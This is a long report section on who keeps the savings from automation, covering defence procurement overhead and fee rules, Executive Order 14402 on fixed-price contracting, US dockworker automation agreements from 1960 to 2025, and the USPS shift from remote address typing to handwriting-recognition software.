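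Accounting rules can distort the decision further. In *Overhead Allocation and Incentives for Cost Minimization in Defense Procurement*, Rogerson studied how contractors divide overhead, meaning shared costs such as buildings, managers and machinery, among their products. Many divided it in proportion to direct labour, the wages of the people who work on each product. If a contractor uses less labour on a product, that product is assigned less overhead, so a government that repays the product's costs repays less overhead as well as less in wages.

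A hypothetical plant makes military aircraft, for which the government repays costs, and airliner parts, which it sells at a market price. Each line uses $20m of labour a year, and the plant has $40m of overhead. A machine that costs $5m a year would save $8m of labour on either line, so it would cut the plant's total costs by $3m.

| | No machine | Machine on the military line | Machine on the airliner line |
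|---|---|---|---|
| Military labour | $20m | $12m | $20m |
| Airliner labour | $20m | $20m | $12m |
| Overhead, including the machine | $40m | $45m | $45m |
| Total cost | $80m | $77m | $77m |
| Overhead charged to the military contract | $20m | $16.9m | $28.1m |
| Cost that the government repays | $40m | $28.9m | $48.1m |
| Change in the company's profit | none | −$8.1m | +$11.1m |

The machine saves $3m on the military line, but the company loses $8.1m by installing it there. The same machine brings in $11.1m on the airliner line, most of it from the government, which pays more for military aircraft whose production has not changed. The example assumes that the military price follows cost immediately, which exaggerates the effect. The distortion also depends on the accounting method. If the plant allocated its overhead by machine hours instead, the company would have a reason to put too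 many machines on the military line.

### Profit on equipment and a share of the savings

From the 1970s Pentagon negotiators tried to correct the bias against machinery by adding an allowance to a contractor's profit, based on the value of the plant and machinery it used. If the machine in the example is worth $25m, the company would need an allowance of about a third of that value every year to break even on the military line. A later version of the Pentagon's guidelines set the normal rate for equipment at 17.5%, which would bring in $4.4m even if officials counted the whole machine. A higher rate would risk encouraging firms to buy too much equipment, as Averch and Johnson found in utilities.

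In the early 1980s, a committee reported in the National Academies' *The Department of Defense, Prime Contractors, and the Machine Tool Industry* that cost-based profits and yearly budgets both discouraged contractors from buying better machine tools. A contractor that bought machinery for one weapon risked losing the orders for that weapon before recovering what it had paid.

The Air Force's Technology Modernization programme, which began with the F-16 fighter in the late 1970s, dealt with both problems in a single contract. The government paid first for a study of the contractor's whole plant, then for advanced development of the most promising technologies and for the design of the improvements. In return the contractor agreed to buy and install the equipment, with a stated investment for each year and a target return. Some contracts split the savings by a formula, and in some the government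 promised to pay off the remaining value of the machines if it cancelled the weapon.

An older programme, Manufacturing Technology, had been paying since the early 1950s to turn laboratory methods into factory ones. The National Academies committee found that often only the contractor that did the work used the result, even though the rules required it to share what it had learned. Three to five years could also pass between the decision to pursue a technology and the request for bids.

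Sharing the savings proved difficult too. A plant might make several products for several government offices, and it was unclear which office's contract should include the deal. Government rules also made it hard to promise compensation if a weapon was cancelled. Officials and contractors struggled most to measure the saving, because they had to estimate what the aircraft would have cost without the machine. Aircraft usually get cheaper to build as workers gain experience, so some of the apparent saving would have come anyway. A contractor due half of any saving also has a reason to argue for a high estimate.

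The Pentagon combined these efforts into the Industrial Modernization Incentives Program and tested it. *DOD's Industrial Modernization Incentives Program* (1985), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the Pentagon begin collecting, at a minimum, figures for the gross benefits and the government's costs. This implies that the test had run without reliable figures for either. GAO also wanted guidance on when a weapon's budget should assume the promised savings, since a weapons programme that spends savings in advance runs short if they never arrive. The Pentagon later changed its reporting rules as GAO had asked. The schemes may well have led to useful investment, but the audit does not show whether they paid for themselves.

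### Peraton and the fee for unused hours

The Pentagon also buys engineering, consulting and computer support, and it often pays for them by the hour. In principle, a contractor on a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract keeps its whole fee when the work takes fewer hours, but a ruling involving the contractor Peraton shows that this isn't true of every such contract.

Peraton provided engineering support to the US Navy under a cost-plus contract with a set level of effort. Its fee per hour was its proposed fee divided by the hours the Navy estimated for each year. The Navy then ordered fewer hours than estimated, and in 2017 Peraton began to quote a higher fee per hour, based on the hours it now expected. The Navy found out when Peraton's subcontractor, Vectrus, asked for a meeting about correcting the fee, and it insisted on the original rate. Peraton received about two-thirds of the total fee and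 claimed roughly $2m more.

The Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, which hears disputes over defence contracts, rejected the claim. Prince, Ramish and Johnson explain in *The Most Important Cost And Pricing Cases Of 2025* that the contract already allowed officials to reduce the fee in proportion to the hours not worked. Peraton pointed to a clause requiring the Navy to modify the order if it changed the estimated hours, but the board read that clause as covering only increases. It also held that the estimates were not guarantees. Prince and colleagues conclude that a "fixed" fee can be fixed per hour, as long as it does not depend on the contractor's costs.

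The case did not involve AI, but the same terms would penalise a contractor that used it. If a contractor with a $1m fee for 100,000 hours, or $10 an hour, uses an AI tool to finish in 60,000 hours, the agency can cut the fee to $600,000. Peraton's contract also let officials make the contractor keep working until it had used up the hours. The agency would then get more work for its money, but the contractor would still gain nothing by finishing early.

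### Who keeps the saving when hourly contractors use AI

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin, and most of it comes from firms with something to sell. The research firm Everest Group warned in February 2026 that clients of computer services firms now expect the same work faster and more cheaply, which reduces the margins of suppliers that bill by the hour. *The Productivity Paradox*, a webaligo blog post on time-and-materials contracts, quotes the warning, which concerns the industry in general and describes an expectation, not a measured saving.

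Federal buyers have pressed for some of the gain. In late June 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, asked large consulting firms which of their projects the government needed and whether federal staff could do any of them. According to *From Billable Hours to Measurable Impact*, on the trade blog Art of Procurement, the GSA also pushed the firms towards contracts that pay for outcomes. An agency that pays for an outcome does not need to know how many hours the work took, but it must define the outcome well enough to check it.

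Suppliers can instead raise the hourly rate. Aprio, an advisory firm, describes how a federal contractor can include the cost of running AI models, and of the people who check the results, in the rate for a category of worker, much as a factory charges for machine time. In the claims example from the first section, the company would have to bill $11.5m with the tool to make the same $1.5m profit as without it. Because it would bill for only 60% of the hours, its hourly rate would have to rise by 16%. If the agency accepts that rate, it saves $5m a year and the company's profit stays the same. If the agency refuses because other firms still charge the old rate, the company has a reason not to use the tool.

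Aprio suggests that the official compare both the rate and the productivity with a traditional engineer's. The comparison is sound if the official can measure output, but the rate is much easier to look up.

Red Cell Partners, an investment firm, has proposed that vendors of AI tools take a percentage of verified savings. In one of its examples, a tool helps officials avoid the legal challenges that delay contract awards and force the Pentagon to buy stopgap services. If the tool saves $9m and the vendor's share is 20%, the vendor gets $1.8m. The proposal revives the shared-savings idea of the 1980s and has the same main difficulty. The savings are hard to verify because nobody can observe a legal challenge that did not happen.

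### Executive Order 14402

President Trump signed Executive Order 14402, *Promoting Efficiency, Accountability, and Performance in Federal Contracting* (2026), on 30 April 2026. It makes fixed-price contracts the default for federal agencies, on the grounds that suppliers have little reason to control costs that the government reimburses. It cites a review that found about $120bn of cost-reimbursement consulting contracts in the 2024 financial year.

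Under the order, an official who wants to use any other contract type must justify it in writing to the head of the agency. Above a threshold, the head, or a delegate who is not a career civil servant, must also approve it in writing. The threshold is $100m at the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), $35m at NASA, $25m at the Department of Homeland Security and $10m elsewhere. The approval rule does not apply to emergencies, military contingencies, research or the development of major systems before production.

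The order also covered existing contracts. By 29 July 2026 each agency head had to review the agency's ten largest contracts without a fixed price, apart from those in the exempt categories, and try to renegotiate them. Agencies report twice a year to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, on the exceptions they have approved. The order does not require them to publish these reports, so the results may not become public.

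*Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) set out the detailed rules on 25 June and gave agencies until 15 July to update their purchasing rules. The memorandum requires the special justification only for contracts at or above the thresholds. For these, officials must get approval before inviting bids. They also have until July 2027 to justify existing contracts with at least 18 months left to run, counting any options to extend. In a contract that allows several suppliers to compete for orders, the rule applies to each order, so an agency outside the three named in the executive order could place several orders of $9m without this approval.

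The memorandum also covers firm-fixed-price, level-of-effort contracts, which agencies could otherwise have easily used to get round the order. An official can use them only with reasonable assurance that the contractor could not get the result with less effort, which will be harder to show for work that AI can speed up. Incentive contracts with a price ceiling count as fixed-price under federal rules, so an agency can still share savings with a supplier without special approval.

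A separate change in the law may let suppliers keep their savings for longer. The defence authorisation act for 2026, which Prince and colleagues summarise, exempts "nontraditional" defence contractors from giving the Pentagon certified data on their costs, unless officials waive the exemption. Nontraditional contractors are broadly firms that do little conventional defence work. The act also raises the contract value above which other firms must provide such data. With less cost data, officials will find it harder to lower a price after a supplier automates.

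The rules were still in draft in the autumn. The law firm Wiley reports in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* that the council in charge of federal purchasing rules published new drafts on 18 September, including one for the part on contract types, and took comments until 19 October. It gave no date for the final rules.

### Earlier attempts, and the problem of development work

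President Obama had already told agencies to prefer fixed prices in a memorandum of March 2009, and Faegre Drinker's *New Executive Order Directs Federal Agencies to Default to Firm Fixed-Price Contracts* (2026) describes the results of such policies under earlier administrations as mixed. Fox Rothschild's *History Doesn't Repeat Itself, But It Often Rhymes* (2026) also draws a parallel with the past in its title.

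Congress set a similar rule for the Pentagon in the defence authorisation act for 2017, which required a preference for fixed prices and senior approval for cost-reimbursement contracts above $50m. The threshold later fell to $25m, and Congress repealed the rule in the act for 2022. The 2026 order has a higher threshold for the Pentagon but also covers civilian agencies. A later president could revoke it without a vote in Congress.

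The main objection to fixed-price contracts concerns work whose cost nobody can predict. In 1988 the US Navy hired McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics to develop the A-12, a stealth attack aircraft, under a fixed-price contract with a ceiling of about $4.8bn. The aircraft grew too heavy, the work fell behind, and the companies said they could not absorb the loss. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney cancelled the programme in January 1991, after the government had paid about $2.7bn and received no aircraft. The lawsuit ended in 2014, when the companies agreed to provide $400m in goods and credits. A fixed price limits what the government pays only if the supplier can absorb the overrun. Boeing absorbed the overruns on the KC-46 tanker, which it agreed in 2011 to develop under a fixed-price ceiling of about $4.9bn, but it has lost more than $7bn on the aircraft and delivered it late.

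The order would exempt development work like the A-12 and the KC-46, so the objection applies mainly to other uncertain work. Mayer Brown's *New Executive Order Makes Fixed-Price Contracts the Government's Default* (2026) warns that where an agency cannot define what it wants, suppliers will often charge more or attach restrictive assumptions to their prices. A benefits agency's new system built around an AI model could be work of this kind. Unless officials can classify it as research and development, they will need either a fixed price or, above $10m, the agency head's signature.

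## US ports: dockworkers' agreements on machines from 1960 to 2025

The fixed-price order of 2026 concerns suppliers that the federal government pays, but no public body pays for moving cargo at most large US ports. At these ports, state or local government owns the land, private companies handle the containers, and agreements between those companies and the dockworkers' unions set the main rules on new machines. West Coast dockworkers gave up many of their work rules in 1960 in return for money. East and Gulf Coast dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and returned to work before settling how far their employers could automate.

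### Who runs a port and who employs its dockworkers

A port authority, a state or local government body, usually owns the docks. Some authorities lease their terminals to private operators, and others run the terminals themselves. GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) covers the ten largest US container ports. Six of them, including Los Angeles and Long Beach, lease out their terminals, and the other four, including Savannah and Virginia, operate their own.

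Port employers bargain in groups. On the West Coast, the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA) negotiates with the International Longshore and Warehouse Union (ILWU). From Maine to Texas, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX) negotiates with the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). Many dockworkers get their shifts through a dispatch hall and may work for different companies in the same week, so one company's promise not to lay them off would give them little protection. Their agreements have mostly promised income from an industry fund instead, whereas many postal workers have a job guarantee.

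Public bodies still influence which machines the terminals buy. Some operators told GAO that they had replaced diesel trucks with electric driverless vehicles to meet California's emissions targets. Federal funding, however, can discourage automation. Congress limited one grant programme for zero-emission port equipment to machines that people operate or maintain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Port Automation and Payroll Fraud* (2025).

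### What West Coast dockworkers sold in 1960

In the 1950s longshoremen on the West Coast still moved most cargo by hand, under rules that limited how fast employers could change the work. A sling could carry no more than 2,100 pounds, and eight men worked in the hold at each hatch. If cargo arrived on a pallet, longshoremen often had to unload and repack it before it could go aboard.

The union's leaders decided in 1957 to consider selling these rules. They had watched trucks and railways take coastal cargo from ships, and they feared that the government would impose a worse settlement if they refused to change (Keesling 1979, *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*). They also believed that they could not resist new methods port by port indefinitely (FoundSF, *Mechanization on the Waterfront*).

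The two sides signed the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* on 18 October 1960. It let employers change work methods, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring men they did not need. The minimum number of men in the hold fell to four, with extra men for cargo that still had to be handled piece by piece. The old limit on sling loads remained only where the work had not changed. The agreement banned "speed-up", which it defined as placing an onerous load on the individual worker. Higher output from machines or better organisation did not count.

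In return the employers put $29m into a fund: $1.5m they had already collected and $5m a year for five and a half years. Of the yearly $5m, about $2m was to guarantee earnings and $3m was for early retirement, lump sums on leaving and death benefits. A man who qualified could leave with $7,920.

The agreement limited the employers' risk. The guarantee applied only when hours fell because of the new methods, not because trade was slack. If the fund ran short, the benefits would shrink in proportion. The commitment covered only men who were already fully registered, "minus attrition", so it shrank as they left. Any stoppage that broke the agreement reduced the employers' payments by up to $13,650 a day. Because the total was fixed, the industry owed no more if it mechanised faster.

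### Tonnage and hours after 1960

| Year | Cargo (million tons) | Hours worked (million) | Tons per hour | Labour cost per ton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19.9 | 23.8 | 0.84 | $4.94 |
| 1966 | 31.2 | 26.7 | 1.17 | $5.02 |
| 1970 | 39.5 | 19.7 | 2.01 | $3.46 |
| 1977 | 56.5 | 12.0 | 4.70 | $3.31 |

Keesling compiled these PMA figures, which count a ton of dry bulk cargo as a fifth of a ton. They are a rough guide, because the mix of cargo changed. The PMA kept much more detailed records from 1960 to 1963 but stopped because it could not adjust for the mix.

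Tons per hour rose by 40% in the first six years, but cargo grew by 57%, so longshoremen worked more hours in 1966 than in 1960. Average hours never fell below the guaranteed 35 a week, and the fund never had to make up anyone's earnings. In 1966 each of 8,726 men received $1,223 from the unused money.

The employers gained too, although their labour cost per ton hardly changed. Hourly labour costs had risen by 43%, so at 1960 productivity labour would have cost them about $7 a ton. Keesling cites an estimate of $120m for their net gain from the agreement, and FoundSF puts the industry's savings at about $200m. On those figures, the fund gave the workers between a seventh and a fifth of the gain, not counting wage rises.

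Much of the early gain came from smaller gangs rather than machines. The economist Paul Hartman estimated that productivity was about 32% higher by 1964, a little more than the PMA figures imply, and considered the end of the restrictive rules the most important cause. Smaller gangs made the work harder wherever men still lifted cargo by hand, and the union filed grievances, complaining that employers were buying too few machines. In June 1965 an arbitrator ordered the employers to supply more forklifts and winches, according to an Air Freight News account of Lincoln Fairley's book *Facing Mechanization*.

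### Containers, and a second bargain in 2008

The 1966 renewal raised the employers' payments to $6.9m a year but dropped the earnings guarantee, which nobody had needed. Most of the money now went to persuading older men to leave. A man of 62 with 25 years' service could collect $13,000, but he lost $83.33 for each month he stayed on after qualifying, up to a total of $3,000.

West Coast container cargo grew from 494,000 tons in 1960 to 8.7m in 1970. A container ship needed about 850 hours of longshore work, compared with 11,088 for an older ship, according to the labour history site Waterfront Action. Hours worked fell by a quarter between 1966 and 1970, and in July 1971 the union began a strike that lasted 134 days, with a court-ordered break. Its demands included a work guarantee and control of container packing. The 1972 settlement guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week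 and required employers to pay $1 a ton on containers that other workers packed or unpacked near the port.

The next big dispute, over computers, closed the West Coast ports for about ten days in 2002 and ended with the union accepting scanners, satellite tracking and cameras that read container numbers. In 2008 the union accepted robots. The clause it agreed to, which is still in the ILWU-PMA's *Pacific Coast Longshore Contract Document*, states that "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals" will displace "traditional longshore work and workers". In exchange, ILWU members got the work of maintaining and repairing the new equipment, except at certain listed terminals where other workers already did it. According to the Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019), the jointly appointed arbitrator later called this a "quid pro quo". Eligible workers who cannot find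 full-time work, because of automation or for any other reason, can now draw up to 40 hours' pay a week until they retire.

The first two terminals to automate were TraPac in Los Angeles, which spent $700m on driverless carriers and stacking cranes, and Long Beach Container Terminal, which spent $1.4bn on a complete rebuild, according to *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022). In 2014 the arbitrator rejected the union's request for more crane operators at TraPac, partly because the stacking cranes ran by themselves at least 70% of the time. APM Terminals then planned to automate part of its Pier 400 in Los Angeles. The union's local branch appealed against the building permit in 2019, although the union's national leaders had accepted the right to automate in 2008. By 2022 APM was testing the equipment, and a fourth terminal had announced plans to automate.

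The 2022–2028 contract sets minimum staffing for any further terminal that automates. For example, the operator must employ one mechanic for each crane that unloads ships, one for every two automated stacking cranes and one for every four driverless vehicles. A terminal with 10 ship cranes, 60 stacking cranes and 80 vehicles would need at least 60 mechanics across all its shifts. The four terminals that had already automated or announced plans to automate are exempt. The contract also requires employers to discuss any use of artificial intelligence that changes how work is done.

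### The East and Gulf Coasts: the strike of 2024 and the contract to 2030

The ILA got its own arrangement for containers in 1960, when an arbitration board ordered shipping companies to pay into a fund for each ton in containers that other workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The rate was 35 cents a ton on conventional ships and $1 on ships with more than two hatches, or more than 40% of their space, fitted for containers. Unlike payments to the West Coast fund, the total paid under this "container royalty" rose with every ton, so it worked as a small tax on container shipping. Employers still pay it, along with later additions.

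On 1 October 2024 ILA members began a three-day strike, their first along the whole coast since 1977. They returned to work with a promise of a 62% wage rise, which would take the top basic rate from $39 an hour to $63 by October 2029. But the rise depended on a full contract, and talks broke down again in November over semi-automated yard cranes. These cranes move part of the way by themselves, while a worker watching by video lifts and places the containers. President-elect Trump publicly backed the union in December. The two sides reached a deal in January 2025, a week before a second strike was due, signed it on 11 March and filed the settlement with the Federal Maritime Commission a week later.

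USMX's *Master Contract*, which runs to 30 September 2030, states that there "shall be no fully-automated terminals developed" during its term. It also bans fully automated container-handling equipment. It defines "fully-automated" as "devoid of human interaction". A separate clause bans remotely operated cranes for loading and unloading ships.

For other technology, the operator must give notice before it buys anything, and it then has 120 days to agree on staffing and protections with the local union. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. After that, an arbitrator makes a final decision. The union can delay a permitted machine for some months but cannot veto it. An operator that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into the local royalty fund.

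The contract allows new semi-automated yard cranes but requires a separate operator for each one whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. If a port added 36 cranes and one person could watch four, it would need 36 operators under this rule instead of 9. At the current top rate of $54 an hour, the extra 27 would cost about $11,700 in basic wages for each eight-hour shift. The cranes can still be worth buying because they stack containers more densely, but the port saves much less on labour. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, which appeared before the contract text was public, reported that the extra jobs would also cover cranes already in use, but the signed contract keeps the existing staffing for those cranes.

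### Do automated terminals move more cargo, or only use less labour?

Nacht and Henry, whose study the PMA publishes, report that the two automated terminals in Southern California handled an average of 510 standard container units per acre between January 2020 and February 2022, against about 350 at conventional terminals nearby. The automated terminals also processed up to twice as many containers per hour of labour. Paid hours at the automated terminals rose by 31.5% between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9% elsewhere in the two ports. Nacht and Henry conclude that automation added work.

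The same figures can be read differently, because the number of containers at the two terminals more than doubled over the period and the labour needed for each container therefore fell by at least a third. Hours rose only because cargo grew faster than productivity, as on the West Coast docks of the early 1960s. Whether automation reduced jobs depends on where that cargo would otherwise have gone. Dockworkers gained if it would have left for Canada or the East Coast, but lost if it would have gone to the terminal next door. The comparison may also overstate the growth in hours if building work had reduced either terminal's traffic in 2015, the starting year.

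The Economic Roundtable, a non-profit research group commissioned by the ILWU, concluded in 2022 that automation at two Los Angeles and Long Beach terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of about 13,000 jobs, according to SupplyChainBrain. That would be a little under 650 jobs. This is consistent with the rise in paid hours, since a terminal can add hours and still employ fewer people than it would have without the machines.

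The studies contain less evidence on how quickly a terminal unloads a ship or serves a truck. One operator told GAO that its automated terminal had doubled its capacity and become the most productive in the country, though the machines broke down more often. Two other operators, one American and one foreign, said that after several years their automated equipment was still slower than conventional equipment. Automated cranes can work poorly in rain and fog, and people have to step in when something unexpected happens. Most of those interviewed agreed that simpler systems, such as gates that automatically read a truck's details, improved performance. GAO looked for data and published studies on the effects of port automation and found too little to draw broad conclusions.

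It is also doubtful that the machines pay for themselves. The UCLA Labor Center (2023) reported that both terminal operators and union representatives questioned the claimed efficiencies, and that there was little evidence worldwide of a positive return on large automation projects. By a rough calculation, if the two Californian terminals did cut 650 jobs, at the $195,000 a year that a full-time ILWU member then earned, they saved about $127m a year in pay, or $161m with health cover. Paying back their $2.1bn investment over 20 years at 5% interest would cost about $169m a year, slightly more than the labour savings, and some operators told GAO that the equipment may wear out sooner. The investment makes more sense for a terminal that is short of land and can fill the extra space with cargo.

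### Did the agreements hold machines back?

Employers have a reasonable case that the agreements slowed automation. By June 2023 four of the ten largest US ports had automated cargo-handling equipment, compared with nine of ten large foreign ports that GAO chose for comparison. Most US ports and operators that GAO interviewed said that labour issues affected their decisions. The PMA's 2019 letter quotes a trade journal's report that uncertainty over staffing disputes had discouraged some West Coast operators from investing before the two sides reformed the arbitration system in 2015. The ILA's contract rules out remotely operated ship cranes, which six of the ten foreign ports use.

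But the West Coast contract has allowed robotic terminals since 2008, and no large port there had remotely operated ship cranes either. By 2022, only four of the 13 container terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach had automated or planned to. Operators gave GAO other reasons for not automating, saying that the equipment could take 10 to 20 years or more to pay for itself. One estimated that a terminal needs at least 2.5m container units a year to have a chance of a return, which is more than most US ports handle. Foreign ports also move more containers from ship to ship, which is easier to automate than loading trucks and trains. Three terminals on the East Coast, one in New Jersey and two in Virginia, have installed semi-automated cranes under that coast's more restrictive contract, and Virginia's publicly run port plans to add 36 to the 116 it already has. The agreements probably explain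 part of the gap with foreign ports, but cost and volume seem to matter at least as much.

The best evidence that sharing the gains made machines acceptable is that the union went to arbitration in 1965 to get more of them. Sharing was easy then, though, because growing trade meant that hardly anyone lost work. Once containers began to cut hours in the late 1960s, a retirement bonus without a pay guarantee was not enough to prevent a long strike. The 2008 agreement gave the union repair work, but crane drivers were not automatically qualified to do it. Members at a few terminals lost shifts, while members along the whole coast shared in the contract's pay and benefits. That may be why the local branch fought the Pier 400 permit after the national union had agreed to automation. Caltrans, California's transport department, reviewed the evidence and found that successful projects involved workers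 early, retrained them and had enforceable terms for the transition.

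## The US Postal Service: address-reading machines and public employees' job guarantees

Unlike dockworkers, postal workers have a single employer, the US Postal Service (USPS), and most of its career employees have had a job guarantee since 1978. Over the same decades, the USPS shifted almost all address reading to software, in one of the first large uses of machine learning by a government.

### How a machine reads an envelope

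In 1982 the Postal Service began to install optical character readers, which photograph an envelope, read the address and spray on a barcode that other machines can sort by. It planned to have up to 14,000 pieces of automation equipment by 1997, at a cost of about $5bn, according to GAO. It wanted to cut its wage bill, which made up 81.7% of operating expenses in 1994. In 2001, sorting 1,000 letters cost about $55 by hand and $5 by machine, according to Washington Technology's *Lockheed Hired to Improve Mail Reader System* (2001).

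The early address-reading machines could read little handwriting, so in 1991 the Postal Service began using remote workers to read the addresses the machines couldn't. When a sorting machine failed to read an address, it sprayed a fluorescent mark on the letter and sent a picture over a telephone line to a remote encoding centre. An operator read the address on a screen and typed enough of it to produce a barcode. About half an hour later, the letter went through the sorter again, and the machine used the mark to match the letter with its barcode.

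From the mid-1990s, software called the remote computer reader tried to read each image the sorter had failed to read, before an operator saw it. It had more time for each address than the sorter did, but in 1995 it could read only 2% of handwritten addresses. Researchers at the State University of New York at Buffalo had been working on handwriting recognition under a postal contract, and their program went into service just before Christmas 1997, according to Saldarini (1999), *Postal Service tests handwriting recognition system*.

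These programs learn from labelled examples. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network, a forerunner of today's AI models, on handwritten digits from envelopes that passed through the Buffalo post office. Reading a whole address is harder, but the postal directory narrows the choice. Once the Buffalo software had a ZIP code and a street number, it could look up which streets in that ZIP code had a building with that number and pick the name that best matched the handwriting. If no name matched well enough, it passed the image to an operator. Accepting weaker matches would have let the software read more addresses, but more letters would have gone to the wrong place.

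### What the 1970 reorganisation changed

Until 1971 the Post Office was a government department that depended on Congress for its annual funding. A strike in March 1970 helped persuade Congress to turn it into an independent body, which is now funded mainly by postage. The Postal Service could borrow from the Treasury, up to $10bn at first, and its own Board of Governors approved large investments. Its engineers therefore argued for machines much as a private firm's would. In the late 1990s, projects meant to save money had to show a return of at least 20% a year. The agency in the first section's claims example had no capital left in its budget, so it could not have argued for an investment this way.

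The same law gave postal unions the right to bargain over pay, which most federal unions lack. Strikes remained illegal, but the provision on *Collective-bargaining agreements* in the US Code lets the two sides send disputes to binding arbitration. The job guarantee came from an arbitrator, James Healy, who ruled in September 1978 that the Postal Service could never lay off anyone then in its regular workforce. Later recruits would get the same protection after six years of continuous service if they had worked in at least 20 pay periods each year. Goldberg (2012), an arbitrator's ruling on a later dispute, sets out this history. Since 1987, most contracts between the Postal Service and the American Postal Workers Union (APWU), which represents the clerks, have also protected regular employees with less than six years' service until the contract ends.

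The guarantee protects employment, but not the location or type of work. The Postal Service can declare clerks surplus and reassign them, often to distant offices or different shifts. In the 2012 case, the APWU wanted clerks who moved into another union's jobs to keep the temporary protection, but Goldberg ruled that they lost it. The Postal Service told him that it had never laid off a clerk.

Managers took the guarantee into account when they bought machines. A 1995 plan for 104 more remote barcoding systems assumed that attrition and reassignment would absorb every hour of clerks' work that the machines saved. On that assumption the investment would return 37% a year, or 30% if the Postal Service captured only 90% of those hours. The guarantee somewhat lowered the machines' value, but they were still well worth buying at either rate.

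### Contractors or postal staff?

In July 1991 the Postal Service decided to contract out all the remote typing, expecting to save $4.3bn over 15 years compared with using career employees. The typists would not touch the mail, much of the work would be part-time, and better software would eventually make the typing unnecessary. Postal contracts allow outsourcing but require managers to weigh five factors first, including cost and the public interest, according to APWU (2008). The clerks' and letter carriers' unions had already filed national grievances in November 1990, and in late 1992 the Postal Service put further centres on hold until an arbitrator ruled.

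The delay worried postal managers. In an investment paper from that autumn, in the file that begins with USPS's *Remote Computer Reading* (1991), they asked for 22 more systems before the ruling because a main supplier planned to leave the business unless it had new orders by early December. They calculated that typing would cost twice as much with postal staff at current pay, leaving no case for the investment. They noted that if the ruling went against them, they could drop the typists and use about 80% of the new equipment with software alone.

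The arbitrator ruled on 20 May 1993 that the Postal Service could use contractors but had to offer the jobs first to current employees who wanted them and could learn the work. Postal officials thought they could comply by staffing a few centres themselves, but in November they agreed with the APWU to bring all the typing in-house by the end of 1996. Career employees would work 30% of the hours, and "transitional" employees, who had lower pay, few benefits and no job guarantee, would work the other 70%.

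GAO's *Postal Service* (1995) compared the costs of the two arrangements over 36 weeks, from July 1994 to March 1995, when both kinds of centre were operating. Typing 1,000 images cost $28.18 with postal staff and $26.61 with contractors, a difference of 6%. Career employees worked only 11% of the hours during that period, so GAO also estimated the cost of other mixes of staff.

| Who types | Extra cost compared with contractors | Extra cost a year at 23bn images |
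|---|---|---|
| 89% transitional, 11% career (as GAO found) | 6% | $36m |
| 70% transitional, 30% career (as agreed) | 14% | $86m |
| The agreed mix, with career-level benefits for transitional staff | 28% | $174m |
| All career | 44% | $267m |

The APWU objected that GAO had compared new postal centres with mature contractor ones. GAO had already left out each postal centre's first 12 weeks, and in the final four weeks the gap was 6.8%, slightly wider than the average. The union also said the comparison ignored the risk of strikes and cost overruns at contractors, which GAO had no basis for pricing. Contractors processed images at a similar speed to postal staff (756 an hour against 729), although only the contractors earned bonuses for speed and paid penalties for falling short.

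The pause may have cost more than the settlement. The 1992 paper projected that the full network would save just under $700m a year from 1997, so delaying all of it by a year would have cost as much as eight years of the $86m annual premium. The dispute probably cost less than that, because the projection assumed cheap contract labour and the programme was already late for technical reasons. An outsourcing clause, not the job guarantee, caused the pause.

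### Paying for each address read

In early 1998 the Postal Service asked its Board for up to $187.5m to improve the reading of handwriting. It planned to pay the supplier, Lockheed Martin, up to $4m for each percentage point by which the software raised the share of handwritten addresses it could read. Postal engineers would test every release on a large national sample of images. The contract did not allow the error rate to rise, so the company could not get a higher score by guessing, and it did not allow the machines to slow down. If the first release gained less than 8.3 points, the Postal Service would owe no more than $15m.

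By the plan's figures, one extra point saved about 205,000 hours of typing a year. At $17.36 an hour, that is worth $3.6m, so the Postal Service would recover a $4m payment in a little over a year and keep all later savings. The supplier was paid soon after each improvement and did not have to worry about a price cut at renewal.

The Air Force's shared-savings contracts of the 1980s had failed partly because it was hard to establish what an aircraft would have cost without the new machines. The Postal Service could measure improvement more easily, because an engineer can run the old and new software on the same hundred thousand envelopes and count how many addresses each reads. Lockheed Martin also employed no typists, so it did not lose business when the software improved, as a company paid to do the typing would have.

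Later contracts kept this method. One from 1999, worth up to $153.8m, added rewards for fewer errors, according to *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (Mayer, 1999). Under USPS's *Letter Recognition Enhancement Program Decision Analysis Request* (2001), payment again depended on tests confirming a gain. The price had tripled since 1998, to about $12m a percentage point, but each point was now a share of about 43bn letters of all kinds rather than 13bn handwritten ones, so the price for each extra letter read had hardly changed.

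The supplier, Lockheed Martin (2000), claimed savings of more than $400m a year. By the 1998 plan's figures, handwritten addresses would account for about $260m of that if the software had gone from reading 2% of them to 75%. The rest could have come from printed addresses, which the company's programs also read better than before.

### How the typing centres closed

| Year | Handwritten addresses read by machine | Remote encoding centres open | Images typed in a year |
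|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | about 25% | 55 | 19bn |
| Early 2001 | about 75% | 32 | – |
| 2013 | nearly 98% | 2 | 2.4bn |
| 2024 | – | 1 | about 0.8bn |

USPS (2024) reports that the last centre, in Salt Lake City, still receives about 2.3 million images a day and that machines can now read about 99% of all addresses. People send far fewer handwritten letters than they did in 1997, so better software explains only part of the fall in typing.

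In 1998 the centres employed more than 25,000 people and cost nearly $600m a year. The Postal Service could shrink them quickly because many of their workers were transitional rather than career employees. Its 1995 plan assumed that 6% of career typists and 50% of transitional ones would leave each year. At those rates, a centre with the agreed mix of the two would lose about 37% of its staff in a year without layoffs. A centre staffed only by career employees would have taken about eleven years to lose half its staff.

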